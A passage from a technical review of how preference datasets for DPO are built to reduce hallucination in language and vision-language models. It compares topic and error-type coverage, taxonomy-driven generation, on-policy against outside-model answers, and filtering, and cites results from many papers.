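Near topics clearly helped only when the model's own embeddings defined nearness. They supplied about 4,000 questions, if the split was even, and gave a slightly higher score than 5,364 questions spread over all the topics. InternLM2-7B, an open model from 2024, showed the same pattern more weakly, with a difference of 2.4 points using its own embeddings and 0.7 to 1.3 points using the other splits. When Gu and colleagues split the data by embeddings of whole questions instead of topics, the difference for Llama was only 0.2 points.

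These differences are not much larger than the noise. Every row of the table splits the same training data in two, so the average of the two scores should be similar in each row. But the average is 69.1% for the split by InternLM2-7B's embeddings and 71.7% for the split by OpenAI's, which the hypothesis does not explain, so scores apparently vary by a couple of points between training runs. The 4.5-point difference probably reflects a real effect, while the 2.4-point difference for InternLM2-7B could be luck.

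The hypothesis also implies that training changes what the model knows, not only how often it gives its better answers. If training changed only how often, the untrained model should catch up when a judge picks the best of many answers. With the best of 256 answers, the untrained Llama scored 81.0% and the trained one 94.1%. Gu and colleagues write that the gap does not close as the number of answers grows. But it shrinks from 22.9 points with one answer to 13.1 with 256, so sampling more answers recovers a good part of the benefit.

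If the hypothesis is right, developers who know what their users ask about should choose training topics close to those subjects. Developers who don't know should spread the topics out, so that few likely questions are far from every training topic. Since another model's embeddings did not help, a developer might have to repeat the selection for each new model.

### Invented objects, wrong attributes and wrong relations

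A dataset can also cover few types of error. Lim and colleagues used AMBER's yes-or-no questions to compare SENTINEL, whose pairs target only invented objects, with their own AVES-DPO, which also checks attributes and relations.

| Model | Preference training | Existence | Attributes | Relations | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 87.4% | 77.7% | 58.5% | 78.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | SENTINEL | 91.4% | 80.0% | 48.7% | 80.3% |
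| LLaVA-1.5-7B | AVES-DPO | 90.6% | 80.4% | 66.6% | 82.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | none | 83.8% | 81.9% | 63.0% | 80.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | SENTINEL | 85.5% | 82.2% | 65.6% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | AVES-DPO | 82.6% | 79.6% | 77.5% | 80.4% |

SENTINEL training made the 7B model better at saying whether an object exists, but its performance on relations fell to no better than chance. Its overall score still rose by 1.5 points. The same method slightly improved the 13B model's answers about relations, so training on objects does not reliably make those answers worse. AVES-DPO improved answers about relations by 8.1 points for the 7B model and 14.5 points for the 13B model, though small losses on the other types cancelled the 13B model's gain.

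Relations make up very little of the AVES-DPO data. For the 7B model's 5,200 pairs, the pipeline checked 19,610 objects, 2,562 attributes and 897 relations. For the 13B model, it checked 1,098 relations, of which about 42% were wrong. It is unclear whether those few hundred errors caused the improvement of 14.5 points, because Lim and colleagues did not train a version without the relation checks, and AVES-DPO differs from SENTINEL in many other respects. For example, SENTINEL's pairs are single sentences, while AVES-DPO's are whole descriptions. If the relation errors did cause the improvement, covering a small number of them can be enough for a large gain.

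The two methods rank in the opposite order on MME's questions about the position of objects, which is also a kind of relation. SENTINEL raised the 7B model's score on these questions from 123.3 to 133.3 out of 200, while AVES-DPO left it unchanged and lowered the 13B model's score from 120 to 100. The AMBER result therefore does not show a general improvement in spatial understanding, and it may depend partly on how AMBER's questions are worded.

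AVES-DPO's coverage also has gaps. Its checks use fixed lists of 148 objects, 38 attributes and 17 relations. The attributes include 23 colours but no numbers, and the relations all describe position or posture, such as "behind" or "sitting on". The pipeline skips scenes with several objects of the same kind because they are hard to verify, so the model can't learn to count dogs from a photograph of three. The 7B model's accuracy on AMBER's number questions barely changed, from 80.7% to 81.0%. On the counting questions in MMHal-Bench, which GPT-4 grades from 0 to 6, its average fell from 2.33 to 0.83. However, there are only 12 of these questions, and SENTINEL's score on them fell almost as far.

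### A dataset balanced across tasks

Some hallucinations appear only when the question is misleading. If a user asks what colour the chair is in a picture without a chair, LLaVA-1.5-7B usually names a colour. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) introduces HalluScope, a benchmark that separates this error from simpler ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B recognised 95% of the objects that were present and correctly denied 89% of absent objects unrelated to the scene, but only 59% of absent objects that would have fitted the scene. When a question wrongly implied that such an object was present, the model rejected the false assumption 6% of the time.

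Pairs of image descriptions do not contain this error, so the researchers built a dataset that does. Their method, HalluVL-DPO, trains on 20,000 pairs from five tasks:

- about 3,300 questions that assume an absent object is present
- about 3,300 questions that assume an object that really is present
- 4,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object is there, like those in POPE
- 6,000 image descriptions
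- about 3,300 questions about a present object in which the rejected answer gets an attribute wrong

Without the questions about objects that are really there, the model could learn to deny every object that a question takes for granted.

GPT-5-mini first expands a caption into a detailed scene description and lists the objects in the scene, as well as plausible objects that are absent. Stable Diffusion 3 generates the image, and an object detector checks both lists against it. For most pairs, the model being trained writes both answers, and a true or false hint about the objects steers at least one of them. For the last task, GPT-5-mini rewrites a correct answer to make it wrong, for example by changing blue and white lights to red and yellow.

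Khayatan and colleagues compared this dataset with the data mix from Antidote, an earlier method that also targets false assumptions. Since the Antidote data are not public, they made their own version with 20,000 pairs: 5,000 for each kind of assumption, 2,000 yes-or-no questions and 8,000 descriptions. They also tested the released versions of SENTINEL and OPA-DPO, the on-policy method of Yang and colleagues. All results in the table are for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

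| Preference training | Rejects a false assumption | Recognises present objects | Denies plausible absent objects | $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 94.9% | 58.5% | 53.0% |
| SENTINEL | 4.8% | 92.1% | 65.4% | 9.0% |
| OPA-DPO | 15.9% | 85.6% | 77.2% | 10.2% |
| Antidote mix | 81.8% | 94.9% | 53.9% | 22.2% |
| HalluVL-DPO | 83.5% | 87.4% | 76.5% | 12.0% |

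SENTINEL gave the best image descriptions but no improvement on false assumptions. Learning to describe images accurately evidently did not teach the model to question what a user takes for granted. This is stronger evidence of a coverage gap than the AMBER results on relations, because the methods differ by nearly 80 points.

The comparison with the Antidote mix is more closely matched, since both datasets have 20,000 pairs and include false assumptions. HalluVL-DPO did much better on plausible absent objects and on descriptions. It recognised fewer of the objects that were present, but its gains did not come only from answering "no" more often, because the average of the two recognition scores also rose. That average was 76.7% before training, 74.4% with the Antidote mix and 81.9% with HalluVL-DPO. The two datasets also differ in how their description pairs are made, so the balance of tasks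 can't fully explain the improvement.

The training settings mattered as much as the data. With the settings from the original Antidote paper, the model rejected 39.9% of false assumptions. When trained on the same data with settings that Khayatan and colleagues found by searching, it rejected 81.8%.

The improvement had drawbacks. On CP-Bench, a separate test of assumptions in questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B went from rejecting 0.5% of the false assumptions to rejecting 71.2%, but it also went from accepting 100% of the true ones to accepting 75.5%. Its score on the perception part of MME fell from 1,493 to 1,360.

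The newer Qwen2-VL-7B performed better before training and lost less from it. On HalluScope, it rejected 58.0% of false assumptions before training and 80.4% afterwards, and still recognised 93% of present objects. On CP-Bench, it accepted 88.0% of true assumptions before training and 75.3% afterwards. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on data made with Qwen2-VL-7B, rejected 64.4% of false assumptions before training and 72.5% afterwards. The gap in coverage is therefore smaller in newer models, but still present.

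Khayatan and colleagues also removed one type of pair at a time from the LLaVA data, keeping the total at 20,000. Because the amount of data stays the same, this comes closest to isolating the effect of which error types the data cover. Removing a type mostly hurt the benchmarks with similar questions, but removing the attribute pairs hurt every benchmark.

The attribute pairs use the same kind of question as the pairs with a true assumption, and differ only in how the answers are made. Khayatan and colleagues conclude that the attribute pairs have a wider benefit because of how they are constructed. A rejected answer that differs from the preferred one in a single detail probably gives a clearer signal than one steered by a hint. The size of the effect is unclear because the chart scales each benchmark from its worst score to its best. The researchers did not remove the descriptions, which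 are the largest group.

A new source of variety can introduce a new bias, as happened with the descriptions. When Qwen2-VL-7B wrote description pairs with a hint for only one of the two answers, the preferred answers averaged 95 tokens and the rejected ones 185. A model trained only on such pairs shortened its captions by more than 70%. The researchers therefore made a third of the description pairs with hints for both answers, and another third by inserting a false sentence into a finished description and letting the model continue from there. The two answers in these pairs are nearly equal in length, but the remaining third of the pairs still has the imbalance.

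### Generating data from a taxonomy

Developers can balance five tasks by hand. For hundreds of subjects, they can use a taxonomy, a list of categories arranged in branches, and generate a set amount of data for each category. This lets them choose the proportions instead of leaving them to the generator, which produces some subjects more often than others.

Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, did this for Chinese text. Their taxonomy is the Chinese government's catalogue of undergraduate programmes, from which they took 724 subjects in 12 disciplines. The pipeline has four steps:

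1. For each subject, a language model proposes types of question in three rounds, then makes their descriptions clearer and more realistic.
2. The model writes a prompt for each type and checks that nothing is missing, such as the article in a request to summarise an article. Another check rejects prompts that a language model cannot carry out, and the model gets up to three attempts to replace them.
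3. Sixty-five models, with between 0.5 and 236 billion parameters, answer each prompt. A program sorts the answers into five clusters by their embeddings and keeps one from each, always including GPT-4's.
4. GPT-4 compares the five answers two at a time and scores them for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness. It makes every comparison twice, with the order of the answers reversed, because models tend to favour one position.

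With GPT-4 as the prompt writer, this produced 27,715 prompts, about 38 per subject, and 261,874 pairs. When DeepSeek-V2 wrote the prompts instead, the distribution over the 12 disciplines was very similar, so the taxonomy rather than the generator determined the broad proportions. The generator can still write repetitive prompts within a subject, and Jin and colleagues did not measure how often it does.

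They trained five models with DPO on this dataset and on two existing Chinese ones. GPT-4o then graded the models' answers on AlignBench, a general test of Chinese ability with a maximum score of 10. Each model in the table had first gone through supervised fine-tuning on open datasets.

| Model | Huozi-RLHF | Chinese-DPO-Pairs | TaP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.63 | 4.99 | 5.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.96 | 5.21 | 5.43 |
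| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.36 | 4.55 | 4.79 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.58 | 4.59 | 5.22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.82 | 5.90 | 6.42 |

TaP came first every time, but the experiment does not show that the taxonomy was the reason. The TaP dataset has 15 to 24 times as many pairs as the other two, and its answers are much longer and come from more models. GPT-4 may also have chosen preferred answers of a kind that GPT-4o rates highly. The paper's best-known claim, that TaP beats a dataset 180 times larger, is about supervised fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues say that the reasons for the strong performance are not well understood. A fair test would use the same models and the same number of pairs, with and without the taxonomy. AlignBench also does not measure hallucination, so whether TaP reduces it is still unknown.

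### New prompts or more pairs from old ones

A developer can enlarge a dataset by writing new prompts or by making more pairs from existing ones. The two older datasets in Jin and colleagues' comparison differ in this way. Huozi-RLHF has 16,918 pairs from only 3,725 prompts, while Chinese-DPO-Pairs has 10,735 pairs, nearly all from different prompts. Despite having fewer pairs, Chinese-DPO-Pairs gave the higher score for all five models in the table, whether or not they had first been fine-tuned on TaP data.

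This fits the idea that new prompts are more useful, but the datasets also differ in other ways. People ranked the answers in Huozi-RLHF, while a model ranked those in Chinese-DPO-Pairs, whose answers are nearly twice as long. When Jin and colleagues used PPO, an older method with a separate reward model, the advantage disappeared, and each dataset gave better results in five of the ten comparisons.

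In Lu and colleagues' experiments on dataset size, adding images also helped more than writing new pairs for the same images, though that comparison was imperfect too. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, new questions on familiar topics gave about two thirds of the gain from adding both new questions and new topics. None of these comparisons changes only the number of distinct prompts while holding both the number of pairs and the source of the labels fixed.

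### Borrowing variety from real documents and existing datasets

A generator given only a category from a taxonomy still has to supply the content from memory. It can instead be given a different real document for each example. Divekar and Durrett (2024), in *SYNTHESIZRR*, developed an early version of this idea for training text classifiers. They found that when a model wrote thousands of examples from one fixed prompt, the examples were repetitive and biased towards well-known people and companies.

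Divekar and Durrett's method starts with a small set of examples, such as 50 per category. It uses each example to search a large collection, such as 30 million news articles or 15 million product descriptions, and keeps documents that are related to the example but not almost identical to it. A language model, usually Llama-2 Chat 13B, then rewrites each document as a new training example with the required label. For instance, it might turn a product description into a negative review. Because the documents differ, no two prompts to the model are the same. Divekar and Durrett report that the method produced much more diverse wording and meaning on six datasets than ordinary prompting with 32 examples.

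For hallucination data, a retrieved document could also serve as evidence for checking which of two answers is correct. Divekar and Durrett did not use documents this way. Their generator could invent details, which is harmless in a made-up review but would ruin a preferred answer. The method is also limited to subjects its sources cover, and a subject that is rare in the collection will be rare in the dataset unless the developer deliberately searches for it.

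Developers of a complete model have a simpler option, which is to sample prompts from the varied dataset they used in the previous stage of training. Glória-Silva, Cardeira and colleagues (2026) did this in *AMALIA-VL*, which describes a vision-language model for European Portuguese. Its main training stage uses 4.7 million examples in 12 categories, including general questions about images, reading text, charts, captions and mathematics. For preference training, they sampled 100,000 prompts from this mix so that the pairs would cover every type of task, but left out examples with bounding boxes, which mark the location of an object. They also added 100,000 pairs from another project, along with safety data.

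If Glória-Silva and colleagues sampled evenly, their sample kept the proportions of the original mix, and the smallest category, science diagrams, supplied only about 150 of the 100,000 prompts. Preference training raised the model's average over 18 benchmarks from 54.5 to 55.1, while its POPE score went from 89.3 to 89.1. The researchers did not compare the mix with any other, so the small gain is weak evidence about the value of covering all the tasks. The POPE result suggests that broad preference data does not necessarily reduce hallucination in a model that already does well on that benchmark.

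Developers can also select directly for differences in meaning. To choose photographs for HalluScope, Khayatan and colleagues repeatedly added the one whose caption was furthest in meaning from all those already chosen. Choosing training prompts this way would leave few subjects without a similar prompt in the set, which should help if Gu and colleagues' hypothesis is right. It would also select odd and faulty prompts, because these tend to differ most from the rest.

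### Missing categories and unreliable labels

A taxonomy covers only what its author thought to list. A catalogue of university programmes includes many academic subjects but has no separate category for everyday tasks such as comparing train tickets. It also weights subjects oddly, since a discipline's share depends on how many programmes the catalogue lists under it, not on how often people ask about it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that listing every use of a language model is difficult, and suggest sorting real user conversations into categories and updating the list as new ones appear. That would find common omissions, but users may not notice or report the hallucinations that matter most.

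Lists of error types can also be incomplete, so a dataset that scores well on every known type may still lack one that nobody has identified. For example, the data behind SENTINEL did not cover false assumptions, and this gap became visible only when researchers wrote a test for it.

The pipeline also has to produce correct pairs for the rare categories on its list. Lim and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the two answers in 500 of their pairs. It preferred the answer labelled as worse in 9.1% of cases for objects, 12.3% for attributes and 14.3% for relations. By this measure, labels are less reliable for the types that occur less often in the data. But GPT-4o may itself be less reliable on relations, so the true difference could be smaller or larger.

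Strict checking can lower the error rate, but it removes difficult examples. Lim and colleagues' pipeline keeps a correction to an attribute or relation only if two large vision-language models give exactly the same correction. Khayatan and colleagues kept 30,000 of 413,700 captions after requiring fluent sentences with at least two concrete objects, and later dropped images in which a detector could not confirm at least one present and one absent object. Unusual scenes are probably less likely to pass such checks, because image generators draw them badly and detectors recognise them less often. Even if a quota maintains the number of pairs in rare categories, the remaining pairs may be the easiest ones.

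## Experiments on which model writes the answers

Several models other than the policy should give more varied answers than one model would, and strong ones should also give more accurate answers. But DPO seems to reduce hallucination most when the policy could plausibly have written both answers in a pair. Other models' answers also differ from the policy's in length, wording and layout, and the policy can learn those differences instead of better grounding.

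Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, measured the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B on answers from different sources. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better. The median was 1.32 on the model's own answers, 2.60 on answers from other models of similar size, and 7.04 on answers that people wrote. The model therefore gave each token (a word or part of a word) an average probability of about 76% in its own text and 38% in the other models' text.

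### How style can lower the DPO loss

The DPO loss on a pair depends only on the margin $m=\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)]$, and each $\log\rho$ is a sum over the tokens of an answer:

$$\log\rho(y)=\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, point out that the loss depends only on the total margin, so it falls by the same amount whether the margin comes from the word that makes an answer true or from the phrasing around it.

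In the example of the dog on the sofa, learning to prefer the lamp to the cat lowered the loss only from 0.693 to 0.626. Now suppose GPT-4V wrote the preferred answer, both answers are 100 tokens long, and training makes each token in GPT-4V's answer 10% more likely and each token in the policy's answer 10% less likely. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin rises to 2.0 and the loss falls to 0.13, although the policy may be no better at telling a lamp from a cat. The pair's weight in later updates also drops from 0.5 to 0.12, so further training on it does little to teach the policy about the lamp.

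A change of style also lowers the loss on every pair at once, while learning to recognise one lamp helps with only one photograph, so the model will probably learn the style first. This shortcut mostly disappears if the two answers differ only in the disputed word, because the shared tokens before that word add exactly the same amount to both sums and those after it add nearly the same amount.

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of rapid fall in the loss when training six open text models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. The loss dropped to almost zero within a few steps when GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers and the policy wrote the rejected ones, but it fell slowly when the policy wrote both. A linear classifier could tell GPT-4o's answers from the policy's with almost no overlap.

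The models trained on GPT-4o's answers complied with far more harmful requests, so their near-zero loss probably does not mean that they had quickly learned to refuse. The researchers also tried to remove the obvious differences between the paired answers in a similar dataset, whose preferred answers came from an existing human-labelled collection. They matched the average lengths of the answers, stripped out formatting, or kept only pairs whose answers were equally relevant. After these changes, the trained model complied with 49% to 60% of harmful requests, compared with 51% before. The differences that matter are apparently too subtle to remove by simple editing.

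Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues found the same problem with medical images. A common way to save money is to use an existing dataset's reference answer as the preferred answer and the policy's own answer as the rejected one. The references tend to be shorter and more structured than the policy's answers. The policy learned to rank such pairs correctly and to match the references' length, but its medical accuracy barely improved.

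*P²-DPO* (2026) makes a more mathematical argument against outside answers: DPO's updates vanish when the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability close to zero, because this probability is the denominator of $\rho(y_w)$. This can't be right at the start of training, because the policy and the reference still give the answer the same tiny probability and the pair has its full weight. The weight shrinks only after the policy has made the answer much more likely. This may happen quickly when the answer's style is unfamiliar, so the conclusion against outside answers could still hold in practice.

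### Own answers against outside answers

Three groups have trained the same policy on its own answers and on answers from other models, keeping the rest of the method largely the same.

| Experiment | Policy | Measure | Untrained | Own answers | Outside answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ (lower is better) | 51.4% | 12.2% | 38.4% |
| Gu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Correct sentences (higher is better) | 49.2% | 77.5% | 59.4% |
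| Nam and Jeong | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Average hallucination score (lower is better) | 25.2 | 3.7 | 11.2 to 16.0 |

All three policies did much better with their own answers, although the outside answers also helped.

Lim and colleagues compared two sets of 5,200 preference pairs, one in which LLaVA-1.5-7B corrected its own faulty descriptions and one in which GPT-4V wrote the corrections. On AMBER, training on the GPT-4V set reduced the share of descriptions with an invented object only from 32.5% to 31.7%, while training on the self-corrections reduced it to 12.6%.

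The researchers also measured how natural each kind of correction was for the policy. For 200 faulty descriptions, they took the average log-probability per token of the corrected version and subtracted that of the original. Before training, the difference was near zero for self-corrections and clearly negative for GPT-4V's corrections. Training on self-corrections made it positive, meaning the policy assigned a higher average log-probability to the corrected descriptions than to the faulty ones. Training on GPT-4V's corrections left it around or below zero. The DPO loss can still be low in that case, because a low loss requires only that the gap between the two answers has shifted toward the corrected one since training began.

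The comparison may exaggerate the importance of which model wrote the answers. The self-corrections had to pass the pipeline's repeated checks, and Lim and colleagues do not mention such checks for GPT-4V's corrections. GPT-4V's own descriptions had a $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ of 29.0% in the same test, so some of its corrections probably contained invented objects. The paper also gives no Cover score for the model trained on GPT-4V's corrections, so it is unclear how much of the self-corrected model's lead comes from mentioning fewer things.

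The checks probably matter a great deal. LLaVA-1.5-7B's rewritten descriptions still had a $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ of 40.2%, even when the pipeline identified the false details for it. Self-correction produces good pairs here because the pipeline discards the many failed rewrites.

The experiment by Gu and colleagues shows that a difference in style within the pair cannot be the whole explanation. An outside model, InternLM2-7B, wrote both answers in each pair, so the two should have been similar in style. Training on these pairs still gave a score 18 points lower than training on Llama's own answers. It reduced false sentences on the 177 test questions from 476 to 297, but also reduced correct ones from 461 to 419. With Llama's own answers, false sentences fell to 161 and correct ones rose to 548. The two datasets ranked in the same order on FactScore, which the researchers did not use to choose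 the pairs.

*Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) suggests another cause, arguing that a policy's most common hallucinations stay common after training on answers from an outside model because the data doesn't directly discourage them. Suppose the policy tends to add a nonexistent cat to descriptions of sofas, while the outside model tends to add a parrot. The pairs then teach the policy to avoid parrots, which it rarely mentioned anyway, but it keeps adding cats.

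This would explain the result with InternLM2-7B, but not the one with GPT-4V, where the rejected answers were apparently the policy's own. Answers from other models therefore seem to cause two problems: the policy can learn style when they are preferred over its own answers, and they may contain mistakes the policy doesn't make when they are used as rejected answers.

In Nam and Jeong's experiment, too, a single outside model wrote both answers. The average hallucination score was 11.2 with answers from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 15.6 with GPT-5 mini and 16.0 with Qwen3-VL-30B. All three are much stronger than LLaVA-1.5-7B and presumably wrote better-grounded descriptions, yet LLaVA's own descriptions made better training data. A strong model makes different mistakes from LLaVA's, and it may also make so few that its best and worst answers differ too little for LLaVA to learn much from comparing them.

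### The same model with a document

Gu and colleagues' most surprising result came from pairs in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote both answers. They added a reference document on the question to the prompt only for the preferred answer, which should have made it more accurate than usual. After training, however, only 39.4% of the model's sentences were correct, ten percentage points fewer than before.

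The counts help explain this. On the test questions, the number of correct sentences rose from 461 to 877 and the number of false ones from 476 to 1,347, as the answers grew from about 5 sentences to about 13. The model had apparently learned to write the long, detailed answers it gives when it has a document to draw on, but without one it filled them with invented details.

Whether an answer is on-policy therefore depends on both the model that wrote it and the prompt. Llama wrote these preferred answers, but it probably would not have written them without the document. Judging a dataset by its labels alone is also risky, because here the pairs with more accurate preferred answers produced a less truthful model.

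### Varying the policy's own answers

Nam and Jeong's method, ViPSy, is designed to get varied and well-grounded answers from the policy itself. The policy, LLaVA-1.5-7B, describes each photograph eight times with random sampling, so the descriptions emphasise different things. Stable Diffusion 3.5 turns each description into a new image. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, lists the objects each new image shares with the photograph and combines the lists into one cue. LLaVA then writes eight new descriptions with this cue in its prompt, and the judge picks two of them as the preference pair.

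If LLaVA hallucinates a cat in a description, the cat will probably appear in the image generated from that description. The cat should not enter the cue, because it isn't in the photograph. The model isn't given the cue during training, so it has to learn to describe the image well without it.

The cue is extra information, like the document in Gu and colleagues' experiment, but both answers in the pair come from a prompt that contains it. If the cue makes LLaVA's descriptions longer or changes their tone, it affects both answers, and the effect should largely cancel out in the loss. The remaining errors are LLaVA's own. In one example, the cue for all the candidates mentioned a bicycle. The preferred description correctly placed it on the left, while the rejected one placed it on the right and added a second bicycle.

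Nam and Jeong also tried simpler ways of making the images for comparison. In the table below, the hallucination score is the average of five scores from Object HalBench and AMBER, and the general score is the average accuracy on three other benchmarks. All results are for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Source of the cue | Hallucination (lower is better) | General ability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 25.24 | 39.53 |
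| No cue | 7.14 | 42.50 |
| Photograph shifted | 5.10 | 43.13 |
| Photograph resized | 4.82 | 42.47 |
| Photograph partly masked | 4.82 | 42.53 |
| Photograph cropped | 4.76 | 42.43 |
| Frames from a generated video | 4.46 | 41.70 |
| Images generated from descriptions | 3.72 | 43.47 |

Most of the improvement came without the cue. When LLaVA wrote eight descriptions and the judge chose two, the score fell by 18.1 of the full 21.5 points. Adding a cue from cropped photographs lowered it by another 2.4 points, and replacing the crops with generated images lowered it by the last 1.0. This replacement requires at least 56,000 generated images for a dataset of 7,000 pairs.

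The difference may not be real. Five runs of the full method imply that its average score has a standard deviation of up to about 0.5, so the ranking of the image methods could be partly due to chance. The difference between having a cue and having none is more reliable.

Using more candidate descriptions per photograph improved the average score a little, from 4.9 with two to 3.5 with sixteen (lower is better). Outside models can also write the descriptions for the image generator without much harm. When GPT-5 mini or one of the larger Qwen models did so, the score was between 4.3 and 5.1, far better than when the same models wrote the answers in the pairs.

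The researchers do not report AMBER Cover, so some of the improvement may come from less complete descriptions. The higher scores on general ability benchmarks suggest that the model did not merely learn to say less, but those benchmarks do not measure how much of an image a description mentions.

The next table gives the smaller gains on the four newer models, each trained on pairs of its own answers.

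| Policy | Hallucination before | Hallucination after | General ability before | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.48 | 8.16 | 64.90 | 66.10 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 6.66 | 5.84 | 48.87 | 50.10 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.66 | 6.78 | 69.07 | 69.77 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 11.52 | 8.70 | 57.97 | 59.53 |

The clearest gains were in the share of AMBER descriptions with an invented object, which fell from 38.8% to 29.4% for Kimi-VL-A3B and from 24.6% to 17.3% for InternVL3.5-8B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved only from 26.4% to 23.3%, which could partly be chance. Nam and Jeong did not train these newer models on outside answers, so their work does not show whether a stronger policy still benefits as much from writing its own.

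### What several models add

The best evidence for using several models comes from Schaffelder and Gatt. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B on answers to the questions in Dolly, a set of human-written instructions and responses. In one version of the training data, a single Llama model wrote all the synthetic answers, while in another, four models from different companies each wrote some of them.

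To check whether the outputs had become less varied, the researchers measured their perplexity under the original Llama model, where a lower score means more predictable text. For the 8B model, perplexity was 1.30 before fine-tuning, 1.26 after training on one model's answers and 1.38 after training on four models' answers. Using four models therefore reversed the loss of variety, but it closed only about a twelfth of the gap between training on one model's answers and training on human answers, which gave a perplexity of 2.68. The models trained on several sources were also better at predicting human text and kept more variety in their wording, though the effect on variety of meaning was smaller.

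These results come from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates the training answers, so variety in the data passes fairly directly into its output. DPO instead learns from the difference between two answers, and Schaffelder and Gatt say it is an open question whether their findings carry over to it. They also caution that using a mixture of models changes more than diversity, because the models differ in style and training.

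Wang and colleagues used DPO, with 10,000 prompts for each kind of task. They write in their abstract that data from several models improves general performance, but for each of the six policies, the average scores on five general benchmarks stay within about two points of each other across datasets.

The exception is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. All six models scored 4 to 11 points higher when GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers than when they wrote both answers themselves. This is the strongest evidence here that outside answers can make a model more truthful. Variety is unlikely to explain the gain, because when a reward model chose both answers from a pool of eleven models, the TruthfulQA scores were within a point of those for self-written data.

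It is also unclear how much factual knowledge the models gained. Mistral-7B-v0.3 improved the most on TruthfulQA, scoring 50% with GPT-4o's answers and 39% with its own. But on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 37% with GPT-4o's answers and 43% with its own. Copying GPT-4o's more cautious tone might be enough to make a model favour the true answers on TruthfulQA without any new knowledge.

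For safety, outside answers were clearly worse. The researchers gave the trained models 100 harmful requests with GPT-4o as the judge of their answers. Depending on the policy, the share of requests that drew a fully harmful answer was:

- 1% to 29% when the policy wrote both answers
- 4% to 39% when a reward model chose both from the pool of eleven models
- 30% to 66% when GPT-4o wrote the preferred answer and the policy the rejected one

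These findings are compatible with the hallucination results. Schaffelder and Gatt measured how varied a model's output is, and varied output can still be false. The general benchmarks mostly test abilities a model already had, which a change of style need not affect. Refusing a harmful request and leaving out an absent object both require a specific change in content, so a policy that learns only the style of the preferred answers will fail at both.

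Hallucination data also need varied subjects and types of error more than varied phrasing. A developer can vary the photographs and questions while the policy writes all the answers. Qiu and colleagues' measurements suggest that a new prompt adds far more variety than a second model does.

When different models write the answers, the judge may also choose an answer because of which model wrote it. Schaffelder and Gatt had Llama-3.1-8B compare pairs of news summaries. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored its own summaries 0.26 higher on average than those from other sources. This bias cannot affect the judge's choice if all the answers come from one policy.

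### Facts the policy does not know

If the policy writes every answer in a dataset and gets a fact wrong in all of them, no judge can pick out a correct version. Drawing more samples helps only up to a point. In Gu and colleagues' test, about a fifth of the sentences in the best of 256 answers from the untrained Llama were still wrong.

ViPSy has a similar limit, although a much larger model helps to make the cue. The generated images mostly show what LLaVA mentioned in its descriptions, so if every description omits a rug, the rug is unlikely to appear in the new images and therefore in the cue. Stronger models would probably have mentioned more objects, but using them to write the descriptions did not lower the hallucination score, which is unsurprising because the score does not reward completeness.

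Corrections from GPT-4V can bring in outside knowledge and work well for DPO if the policy first learns to write like them. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4V make small corrections to the policy's answers, fine-tuned the policy on the corrected versions, and then trained it on the pairs with DPO. In Nam and Jeong's comparison, LLaVA-1.5-7B trained this way has an average hallucination score of 6.2, slightly better than the 7.1 from choosing among its own answers without a cue.

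Another option is to edit the policy's own answer as little as possible. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues replace only the wrong medical statements with information from the reference. If the answer was already right, they insert a plausible error to make the rejected version. They compute the loss only on the words that differ. With Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a small general model from 2025, this raised the average score on medical questions and X-ray reports by about four points, while plain DPO left it about the same. But their method also trains on images with the relevant region blurred by noise and adds a penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference model. Without that penalty, a score for the accuracy of the reports fell by 22 points, so the editing alone does not explain the gain.

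Both methods correct errors about an image that the policy receives as input, so it can in principle learn to recognize the rug or the lesion. When the missing fact is not in the input, such as the history of the hei-tiki, the policy has nothing to base the corrected answer on. Such pairs may train it to state details without any basis, as seems to have happened with the reference documents. For these questions, it is probably safer to make the preferred answer one that leaves the detail out, or to supply the document both in training and in use.

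## Experiments on filtering, selecting and weighting pairs after generation

Some generated pairs repeat one another, some have the worse answer marked as preferred, and some are too easy to teach the policy much. Most pipelines clean up the pairs before training by removing duplicates, checking facts, ranking the answers and choosing two for each pair. Some also train on only part of an answer, give pairs different weights or select a subset. All these steps aim to raise pair quality, and many also change which subjects and errors the dataset covers.

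### Removing near-duplicates

To remove exact copies, a program computes a short fingerprint of each example and drops any whose fingerprint matches an earlier one. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, fingerprints a preference pair by its prompt and both answers together. If it used only the prompt, it would delete most of a dataset of image descriptions in which thousands of photographs share the prompt "Describe this image." For such data, the fingerprint should also include the image.

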